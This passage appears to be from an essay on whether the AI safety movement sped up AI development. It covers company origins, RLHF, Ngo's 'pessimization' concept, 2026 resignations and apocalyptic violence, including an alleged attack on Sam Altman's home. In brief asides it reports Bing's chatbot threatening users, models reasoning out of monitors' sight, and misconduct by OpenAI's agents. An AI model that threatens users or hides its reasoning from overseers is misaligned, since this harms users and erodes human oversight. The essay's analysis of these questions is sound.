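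Rotblat later asked colleagues who had shared his motive why they had stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. When they chose to stay, the project had money, staff and new purposes, so it no longer depended on the fear that had started it.

Einstein and Szilard asked for more research and got it. The people who warned about AI mostly wanted researchers to be more careful, so if they sped up its development, they did so by accident.

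### How three AI companies began

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the movement inspired the companies it now fears. Most of the links in the table come from that article, which is a critic's account, but the main facts are well known.

| Company | Personal links | Early money from the movement | Founders' stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
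| DeepMind, 2010 | A founder met the investor Peter Thiel at an event held by Yudkowsky's research institute | Thiel, who was a donor to the institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the movement | To build general AI; co-founder Shane Legg had also given talks on its dangers |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety months before they co-founded the company | $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, which gave it a seat on the board | To develop AI for everyone's benefit, and not leave it to Google |
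| Anthropic, 2021 | The founders came from OpenAI; one of them, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy | Tallinn, and later $500 million from FTX | To put more emphasis on safety |

The early money probably mattered most for DeepMind, because few investors in 2010 would pay for research on general AI. Later the companies depended much more on outsiders. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was small by comparison, and OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received it.

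The evidence about motives is stronger. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This is the same reasoning as in 1939, with Google in place of Germany. The email stayed private until a court case made it public years later, so Altman wasn't using it to improve OpenAI's image. In 2023 he said publicly that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. That remark is weaker evidence, because Altman may have been teasing a critic.

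In 2013, Landau-Taylor asked two of the movement's leaders whether raising awareness might lead people to speed up the research. Although both already knew the argument and thought it plausible, neither explained why the benefits of raising awareness would outweigh that risk. They had mostly imagined a race between countries, but the race that followed was between American companies, some of whose founders had heard the warnings directly.

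### How safety research made AI more useful

The movement may also have sped up AI through its own research. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and he includes himself among the people he criticises.

Much of Ngo's history concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI to behave as people want. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Researchers then train a second model to predict these choices, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, using simple simulated tasks. They hoped to build on it with methods for overseeing AI that is too capable for people to judge unaided.

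The method worked better on stronger language models, and this became a reason to build them. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 advanced chips. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed the strategy internally, while their colleague Geoffrey Irving supported it.

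OpenAI researchers then worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Some of them regarded it as safety work because a model that can check facts should be more honest. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, grew out of this project and the work on human feedback. A member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer product at the time and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

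Safety researchers also helped bring the approach to the other two companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, whose leaders had doubted that language alone could lead to general intelligence. He persuaded colleagues that they were falling behind, helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020, and later led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, said afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment research. In Ngo's view, Anthropic's researchers were creating the kind of system they wanted to make safe.

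Safety researchers also defended faster progress as a way to reduce "overhangs", which are stocks of unused resources, such as chips or simple ideas, that would let AI improve suddenly once someone exploited them. They argued that using up these resources early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people used this argument for investment, algorithms and public awareness in turn, and each time assumed that something else would limit progress. If they speed up every input, nothing is left to slow AI down later. Altman made the argument about computing power, then sought enormous sums to build more chip factories, which would increase the supply that was supposed to limit progress.

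Ngo argues that people who often achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that doesn't hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. The history is good evidence that safety researchers contributed to the products, but it can't show how the world would look if they had not.

### Christiano's defence

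In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work. He argues that researchers needed to try a basic method before they could study its failures or build better ones. Many of the more ambitious proposals also require a model to learn from human judgements. He thinks commercial developers would have adopted human feedback before long, and that training a model on examples of good conversation would have worked nearly as well. He also makes the overhang argument, because he expects the most useful safety research to happen when people can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

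Christiano also wrote that human feedback was not yet very important to companies' profits. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong disputed this in the comments, estimating that ChatGPT alone had caused about $10 billion of extra investment and crediting most of its success to human feedback. He put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the extra $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano agreed that this was plausible, and estimated that it would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar of AI investment, because more of it went towards general AI, which would raise the effect to three to ten weeks. Christiano later guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps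 a few days.

Two pieces of evidence support Habryka's view of the importance of human feedback. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that was trained without it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently lacked this training when it appeared in February 2023, insulted and threatened users. Neither is conclusive, because the first model had been trained to please the same kind of people who judged it, and Microsoft had released its chatbot in a hurry.

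A few days per person can also add up. If thirty safety researchers each brought powerful AI forward by three days, together they would have brought it forward by three months, though nobody knows how much their contributions overlapped. That is still much less than the years some critics have in mind.

Another reader objected that if others would have developed the method anyway, the safety benefits would have come anyway too, and the work made little difference for better or worse. Christiano replied that doing something earlier and differently still has effects, as with most scientific work. That is fair, but it applies to harms as well as benefits, so neither defenders nor critics can count one in full and dismiss the other as inevitable.

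### Pessimization or ordinary failure

Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for achieving the opposite of one's stated goal. He distinguishes three forms:

- In direct pessimization, an enemy deliberately does whatever harms your interests most.
- In indirect pessimization, your own actions help other people bring about what you oppose, though they aren't trying to hurt you.
- In perverse pessimization, members of a movement themselves work against its goal, for instance because they would lose status or a community if it succeeded.

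Ngo's main example of the indirect form is the early campaign about AI risk. Campaigners told ambitious people that AI would be enormously important but could suggest few ways to make it safer, so some of those people founded companies. His history of the three companies is closer to the perverse form. He thinks many researchers wanted to do something that felt important, and that money and prestige made them accept weak arguments for doing it.

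One critic of the concept replies that it makes ordinary failure look mysterious. A movement that takes on a worsening problem will be close to the people who make it worse, whether or not it influences them. Its members also make mistakes, and opportunists borrow its language. Communists replaced one tyranny with another, and environmentalists may have increased the use of coal by opposing nuclear power. Each case has its own causes, and using a single word for all of them can stop people from looking for those causes. The critic also thinks Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. Without the AI safety movement, the people most interested in advanced AI might have been optimists who barely noticed the risks.

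The critic is right that examples of movements that backfired don't show how often this happens, because nobody compiled a matching list of movements that failed or succeeded without backfiring. The concept is more useful when it leads to a prediction. If Ngo is right about incentives, we should expect safety researchers to keep finding new reasons to do work that also makes AI more capable, even after their earlier reasons have failed. The changing overhang arguments fit this prediction, though a critic could call them honest mistakes.

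Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, gives an example of these incentives. In early 2023 the group discussed several simple ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and carried on with theory. Outsiders gave it almost no credit for this, and it struggled to keep staff and raise money. People who join a leading company and later criticise it get far more attention than those who never joined. If this is typical, the movement rewards people for first contributing to the danger, even if no one intends that.

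### Would less cautious developers have arrived anyway?

Landau-Taylor expects the movement to repeat its mistake, this time with governments. If campaigners persuade the United States that AI will decide the future, it may develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies. Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help, because American institutions seem to be getting less competent and a later government might handle the technology worse.

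The evidence on governments is mixed. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but it was thinking of China and had little sympathy for people who feared extinction. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw models, so it is willing to restrain a company as well as promote the industry. The argument about delay also leaves out technical research. Many campaigners want more time for researchers to learn how to control advanced AI, and this knowledge can accumulate even while governments get worse.

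The main counterargument is that other people would have built advanced AI anyway, with less concern for safety. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for ordinary work on language. Alec Radford's early GPT work at OpenAI also had nothing to do with alignment. Chips were getting cheaper every year, so many others could soon have afforded the experiments that only OpenAI would pay for in 2019. Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have started the race to build ever larger models. Even Ngo thinks Hao is wrong because she underestimates how much the cost of computing was falling.

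But the counterargument shows only that someone would have built these systems eventually. Google had the researchers, the chips and the transformer, yet its leaders gave large language models full priority only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Without ChatGPT, these systems could have arrived a few years later, and safety researchers might have used that time well or wasted it.

Ngo makes a sharper objection. Many of the people most likely to build such systems first, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, had gone into AI because they feared it. Each group could say that if it held back, another would go ahead. Each may have been right about its own choice, but if all three had held back, nobody with the same plans would have been ready to replace them. A researcher using this argument properly would have to ask what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way stopped.

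Supporters of the movement also say that critics should count its benefits as broadly as its harms. If critics blame it for three companies, they should also credit it for the people who test those companies' models and for much of the public's knowledge of the risk. Without the movement, AI might have arrived somewhat later in a less prepared world.

### A small model of the disagreement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 20 per cent if the movement didn't exist. The movement speeds up AI, which raises the risk by 2 percentage points to 22 per cent, for instance because there is less time to prepare. The movement makes the world safer only if its safety work removes more than 2/22 of that risk, or about 9.1 per cent. If the work removes 5 per cent of the risk, 20.9 per cent remains and the movement has done harm overall. If it removes 15 per cent,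 18.7 per cent remains and the movement has helped.

The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger acceleration.

| Risk added by acceleration | Risk before safety work | Cut needed to break even | Risk after a 5% cut | Risk after a 15% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 20.2% | 1.0% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| 2 points | 22% | 9.1% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| 10 points | 30% | 33.3% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

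People who think the movement brought AI forward by a few days will find the first row most plausible, and in that row even modest safety work is enough to offset the harm. Those who think it started the race will find the last row more plausible, and there a 15 per cent cut still leaves the world much more dangerous. So two people can agree about how good the safety research is and still disagree about whether the movement has helped.

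Nobody can measure how much risk there would be without the movement, how much acceleration adds, or what share of the risk safety work removes. Investment and the speed of progress are measurable, but estimating how much risk a month's acceleration adds requires a theory of what people would have done with that month. Safety benchmarks don't measure how much risk safety work removes, since scores on some of them rise with a model's general ability, as research on safetywashing found.

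The model also assumes that the movement caused the whole cut. Companies have their own reasons to make products that follow instructions and don't embarrass them. If they would have done half of the safety work anyway, the movement's share of a 15 per cent cut is 7.5 per cent. In the middle row the risk is then about 20.4 per cent, and the movement has done slight harm after all. Safety work is therefore most likely to do more good than harm if it reduces the danger without making AI much more useful, and if companies wouldn't do it for profit.

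### Leaving or staying in 2026

In 2026 this disagreement became a public argument about whether people who fear AI should work for the companies that build it. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

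On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and included Steven Pinker, the critic of the Doomsday Clock. The signatures are good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but signers with such different views are unlikely to agree on what its staff should do.

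Anthropic has long justified its work by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better if developers who care about safety are among the leaders. This is the earlier argument about less cautious developers, and it again doesn't account for how much Anthropic's own work speeds up other developers.

In the comments on Ngo's history, Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that alignment research had often made AI more profitable, but doubted that its benefits were close to zero. Today's models could cause much more damage than they do, but mostly refrain. They also write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so this second benefit is shrinking.

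Marks also concedes a good deal to the critics. He thinks speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way for people to improve the world. He recommends outside evaluators and government institutes, as well as safety teams inside the companies. He thinks joining a company to influence its leaders is a weak plan, because staff will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research. In his experience Anthropic's leaders listen to good arguments, though he admits that if they had tricked him into believing this, they could trick others too.

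In September, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimates the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He thinks no company, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it acted well. A critic who had also worked with OpenAI replied that the company had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with little integrity, and that Christiano would now be unable to speak honestly about the company.

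Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee has formal authority to stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This authority doesn't clearly cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, where much of the danger could arise if AI is doing the research. The best evidence that Christiano's choice was right would be the committee stopping something that managers wanted to do. If that never happens, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the managers were careful or the committee was weak.

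How much a resignation achieves depends partly on whether the person can explain it. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the project went on as before. When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard agreement restricting what former staff could say about the company, and he did not discuss the agreement publicly until readers asked him in 2026. Coxon explained the decision to leave Anthropic, and public attention to AI risk rose sharply. Someone who stays can try to preserve the same freedom by stating in advance which company actions would make them resign, so that others can see whether they keep their word.

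## When expectation of the end leads to violence

Nearly everyone who expects the end of the world is peaceful. In a survey by Billet and colleagues, about 29 per cent of American adults thought it would come in their lifetime, which implies more than 70 million people. The Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse to serve in any army, have about nine million members. Scholars of apocalyptic violence mostly discuss a handful of much smaller groups. Nobody has a full list of groups that expect the end, so there is no reliable figure for the share that become violent. Wessinger, who has studied the violent cases closely, recalls Melton pointing out several times that such groups are not necessarily violent.

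### Three routes to violence

Wessinger classifies violent cases by the group's situation when the violence happened. Some groups are assaulted because the police or other citizens see them as a threat. On 28 February 1993, federal agents raided the home of the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas, to arrest their leader, David Koresh, and look for illegal weapons. Four agents and six Branch Davidians died. In the first 24 days of the siege that followed, negotiators persuaded 35 people to come out. But whenever adults left, other agents punished those still inside, for instance by cutting off the electricity or playing deafening noise at night. Wessinger thinks this strengthened their faith in Koresh, who had prophesied that outsiders would kill them. On the 51st day, the FBI attacked with tanks and tear gas, a fire broke out, and 76 people died.

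Other groups are fragile. Their members use violence to save the goal that matters most to them when internal problems and outside pressure together make it seem about to fail. The Peoples Temple wanted above all to keep its community together at Jonestown, a remote settlement in Guyana. In November 1978 a US congressman came to investigate complaints from relatives, and some residents decided to leave with him. Gunmen from the settlement killed him and four others, and more than 900 people then died at Jonestown in a mass murder and suicide that their leader, Jim Jones, ordered.

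Revolutionary groups want to overthrow the existing order. Their members usually divide the world into good and evil and believe that enemies are conspiring against them. These groups can kill the most people, especially if they take over a state, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia, where about two million people died. Groups with too few supporters for a revolution may turn to terrorism, as al-Qaeda did.

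A group can move from one situation to another. Wessinger thinks the Branch Davidians probably became fragile in their last minutes and set the fire themselves to fulfil a prophecy of baptism by fire. A government inquiry led by former senator John Danforth also concluded that they started the fire. Danforth blamed Koresh and his followers for the deaths, but Wessinger puts much more of the blame on the agents.

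People who want to avert a catastrophe can be violent too. Wessinger's example is the Nazis, who believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. People who think the end is preventable could persuade themselves that killing would help, a reason for violence that people who are only waiting for God to act don't have.

The groups in these cases often live apart from other people and forbid members to criticise the leader, and their members have often given up outside friends, jobs or money. Some of these conditions are also commitment mechanisms, which peaceful groups use to keep people involved. Many monasteries, for example, are isolated and demand obedience without becoming violent. Wessinger derived the three categories from groups that had already become violent, so they can't show how often the same conditions lead to violence.

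### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a small yoga school in Tokyo. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed ten former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), which tries to explain how the group came to commit mass murder. Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, expected a nuclear war around the end of the century. At first he taught that Aum could prevent or limit the disaster by training enough people, perhaps 30,000, to reach enlightenment.

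The most committed members gave Aum their property, broke with their families and lived in its communes. In 1988 a member died during harsh religious training, and the leaders hid the death because they wanted the government to recognise Aum as a religion. A few months later they killed another member, who knew about the death and wanted to leave. Asahara taught that a guru could benefit people by killing them, because this kept them from accumulating bad karma. In November 1989 his followers murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son.

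Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament in 1990, and all lost badly. After this he put less effort into preventing the catastrophe and more into making sure Aum would survive it. He also predicted an earlier date for the war and claimed that enemies were attacking the group. Lifton writes that Asahara eventually set out to cause the catastrophe he had predicted, and calls this "forcing the end". In March 1995 his followers attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

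Asahara also had a more practical motive. The police were about to raid Aum, and a Japanese court later found that he had ordered the attack to disrupt their investigation. This fits Wessinger's description of a fragile group, and Wessinger's earlier work classifies Aum as one. The two explanations are compatible, since a man who expected a final war could easily see a police raid as its start.

Aum's leaders committed their first murder to hide an earlier death, and it had little to do with the apocalypse. Each crime gave them more to hide. Most of the group's roughly 10,000 Japanese members shared the belief in a coming war but knew nothing about the killings.

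### The Zizians

The group that outsiders call the Zizians has about ten known members, according to Courthouse News. The name comes from the blogger Jack "Ziz" LaSota, who moved to the San Francisco area in 2016 and hoped to join the rationalist and effective altruism movements. LaSota later fell out with rationalist organisations, accused them of serious misconduct and was arrested at a protest against one of them in 2019. The authorities describe LaSota as the group's apparent leader. LaSota's lawyers reject the words "Zizian" and "cult", Courthouse News reports in *Lawyers for Jack 'Ziz' LaSota seek competency review*.

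News reports connect the group with six deaths. The table follows the Associated Press account in WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), with later developments added. The charges are allegations.

| Event | Who died | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind in California, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group, whom Lind shot | Two other associates face charges that include Borhanian's murder; trial due in January 2027 |
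| Shooting in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026; she had earlier denied any role |
| Killing in California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | An associate faces a murder charge |
| Shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and an associate named Bauckholt | Another associate has pleaded not guilty to murder; prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |

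Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025. The state charged them with trespassing and gun and drug offences, and postponed their trial from February to June 2026. Blank was released with GPS tracking on bail of $15,000 (Fortune, 2026), while the other two stayed in custody. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive and will act as her own lawyer in that case, according to Fenton (2026).

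Members reportedly share radical beliefs about animal rights, veganism, gender and AI. Fear of AI may have helped bring them together, but it explains little about who died, since none of the six was building AI. Lind had sued the group for unpaid rent, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the first attack. If they are right, a rent dispute led to an attack, which then led to a killing, much as Aum's leaders killed to hide an earlier death.

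### Abusive groups around the rationalists

The Zizians are one of several troubled groups to come out of the rationalist community. Brennan, who belongs to the community, interviewed people who had been in or close to some of them for the essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), published in the magazine Asterisk. Besides the Zizians, the essay discusses Leverage Research, an organisation that some former members say harmed them psychologically, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival.

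Brennan thinks part of the attraction comes from Yudkowsky's early writings, which seem to promise that people who learn to think well can join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Some readers arrive hoping someone will show them how, which makes them easy to exploit. Rationalists also admire people who act on an argument even when its conclusion is strange. This can be a virtue, but it removes the protection most people get from ignoring arguments with terrible conclusions.

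The worst groups were also isolated. Members lived, worked and had relationships with the same few people, and spent many hours analysing one another's minds. If they believed the world's survival depended on the group, mistreatment could seem minor by comparison. Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the group, and not to depend on one person or organisation for a job, a home and emotional support.

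Brennan chose groups that had gone wrong, so the interviews can't show how common such groups are. But their members can be roughly compared with the thousands of other rationalists who read the same writings and worry about the same danger without joining a similar group. Fear of AI is therefore not enough to produce an abusive group, although it may make one worse.

The community also brings people who disagree about AI into close contact. In the Religion News Service article *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Brennan describes parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Such contact is uncomfortable, but it is the opposite of the isolation at Jonestown.

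### The attack on Sam Altman's home

An attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026 had a much clearer connection with AI. Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). On 10 April, he allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

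According to the complaint, police found him with a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He had also written about "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, Associated Press, 2026).

The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered weapon, and the explosives charge carries at least five years in prison. California has charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes, and the state charges carry 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life", according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

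Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it then. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

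### Do extreme warnings cause violence?

The argument about who was responsible began the same day. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop quickly, wrote that people who preach for an "apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. Religion News Service reported that Moreno-Gama had called himself an "AI safetyist" in a January podcast interview and named Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack, said that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed people like Andreessen who oppose regulation.

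The legal part of Andreessen's claim is weak. Since a 1969 Supreme Court decision, Americans can be punished for advocating crime only if they intend to cause lawless action right away and are likely to succeed. A prediction that AI will kill everyone, together with a demand for a treaty, falls far short of that standard.

Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill eight billion people may regard killing those executives as self-defence. Officials who expected mass famine justified forced sterilisation in a similar way. Critics point to a 2023 article in *Time*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks an international ban. He was describing how states might enforce an agreement, but a disturbed reader could take it as a justification for violence by individuals.

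Even on the most pessimistic view of AI, an attack on one OpenAI executive would make no sense. The company would appoint a successor, its competitors would carry on, and the public would probably become less sympathetic to people who warn about AI. Those who say that everyone may die should explain this too, because it isn't obvious from the size of the danger.

Those who reject Andreessen's claim say that illness and isolation explain such attacks better. Research on terrorists who act alone partly supports this view. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) studied 119 of them and found that about a third had a history of mental illness and just over half were socially isolated. Emily Corner and Gill later found that mental illness was far more common among terrorists who acted alone than among members of terrorist groups. But many of the 119 were not isolated, and most had no known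 history of mental illness. The great majority of people with psychosis never attack anyone, so a diagnosis by itself explains no more than a belief does.

Almost everyone who fears AI is peaceful, as defenders of the movement also point out, but the belief could still cause violence. If two million people expected AI to kill everyone soon, and that belief drove two of them to attack somebody, it would have caused two attacks even though 99.9999 per cent of the believers were peaceful.

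If the allegations are true, warnings about AI almost certainly influenced Moreno-Gama's choice of target. It is much harder to say whether he would otherwise have attacked someone else, or nobody. Violence against executives also occurs without predictions of catastrophe. In December 2024, for example, a gunman killed the head of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer.

To look for an effect, researchers could count threats and attacks against AI staff before and after September 2026, when public attention to extinction rose sharply, and compare the change with the change in threats against executives in other industries. A rise only in AI would support Andreessen, although AI companies also gave people other reasons to be angry that year, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

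Gill and colleagues found that in nearly two-thirds of the cases the attacker had told family or friends what they intended. Moreno-Gama had reportedly discussed violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI chat server. People who run such servers can take this kind of talk seriously, contact the person and call the police if a threat seems real.

### Effects on the AI safety movement

AI safety advocates overwhelmingly denounced the attack, according to Religion News Service. PauseAI and Stop AI had already condemned all violence in late 2025, after the alleged threat to OpenAI's offices. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer then that violence can "bring the whole movement down" by making it seem tarnished. In the same article, Leicht worried that a popular movement would lead people to associate serious organisations with its most extreme protesters. Wasow's findings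 on violent protest and votes make these fears reasonable, though a riot involving thousands of people is quite different from one man's attack.

So far there is little sign that the attack seriously damaged the movement. Illinois passed its law on independent audits three months later, and more than 1,000 people signed the November statement against Anthropic. But the movement might have achieved more without the attack, and the misconduct of OpenAI's agents that summer probably shifted opinion in its favor. Pollsters could get better evidence by reminding only one of two similar groups of the attack before asking both about AI regulation.

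Some of the damage might not appear in polls. The U.S. attorney in San Francisco said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy. That would be a reasonable response to an attempted murder, but investigators could also begin to watch peaceful campaigners who want the same policies, and companies might stop talking to their critics. Wessinger's account of Waco is a reason for caution. She argues that agents who thought of the Branch Davidians as a "cult" found it easier to justify force, and that the pressure drew the group closer to its leader.
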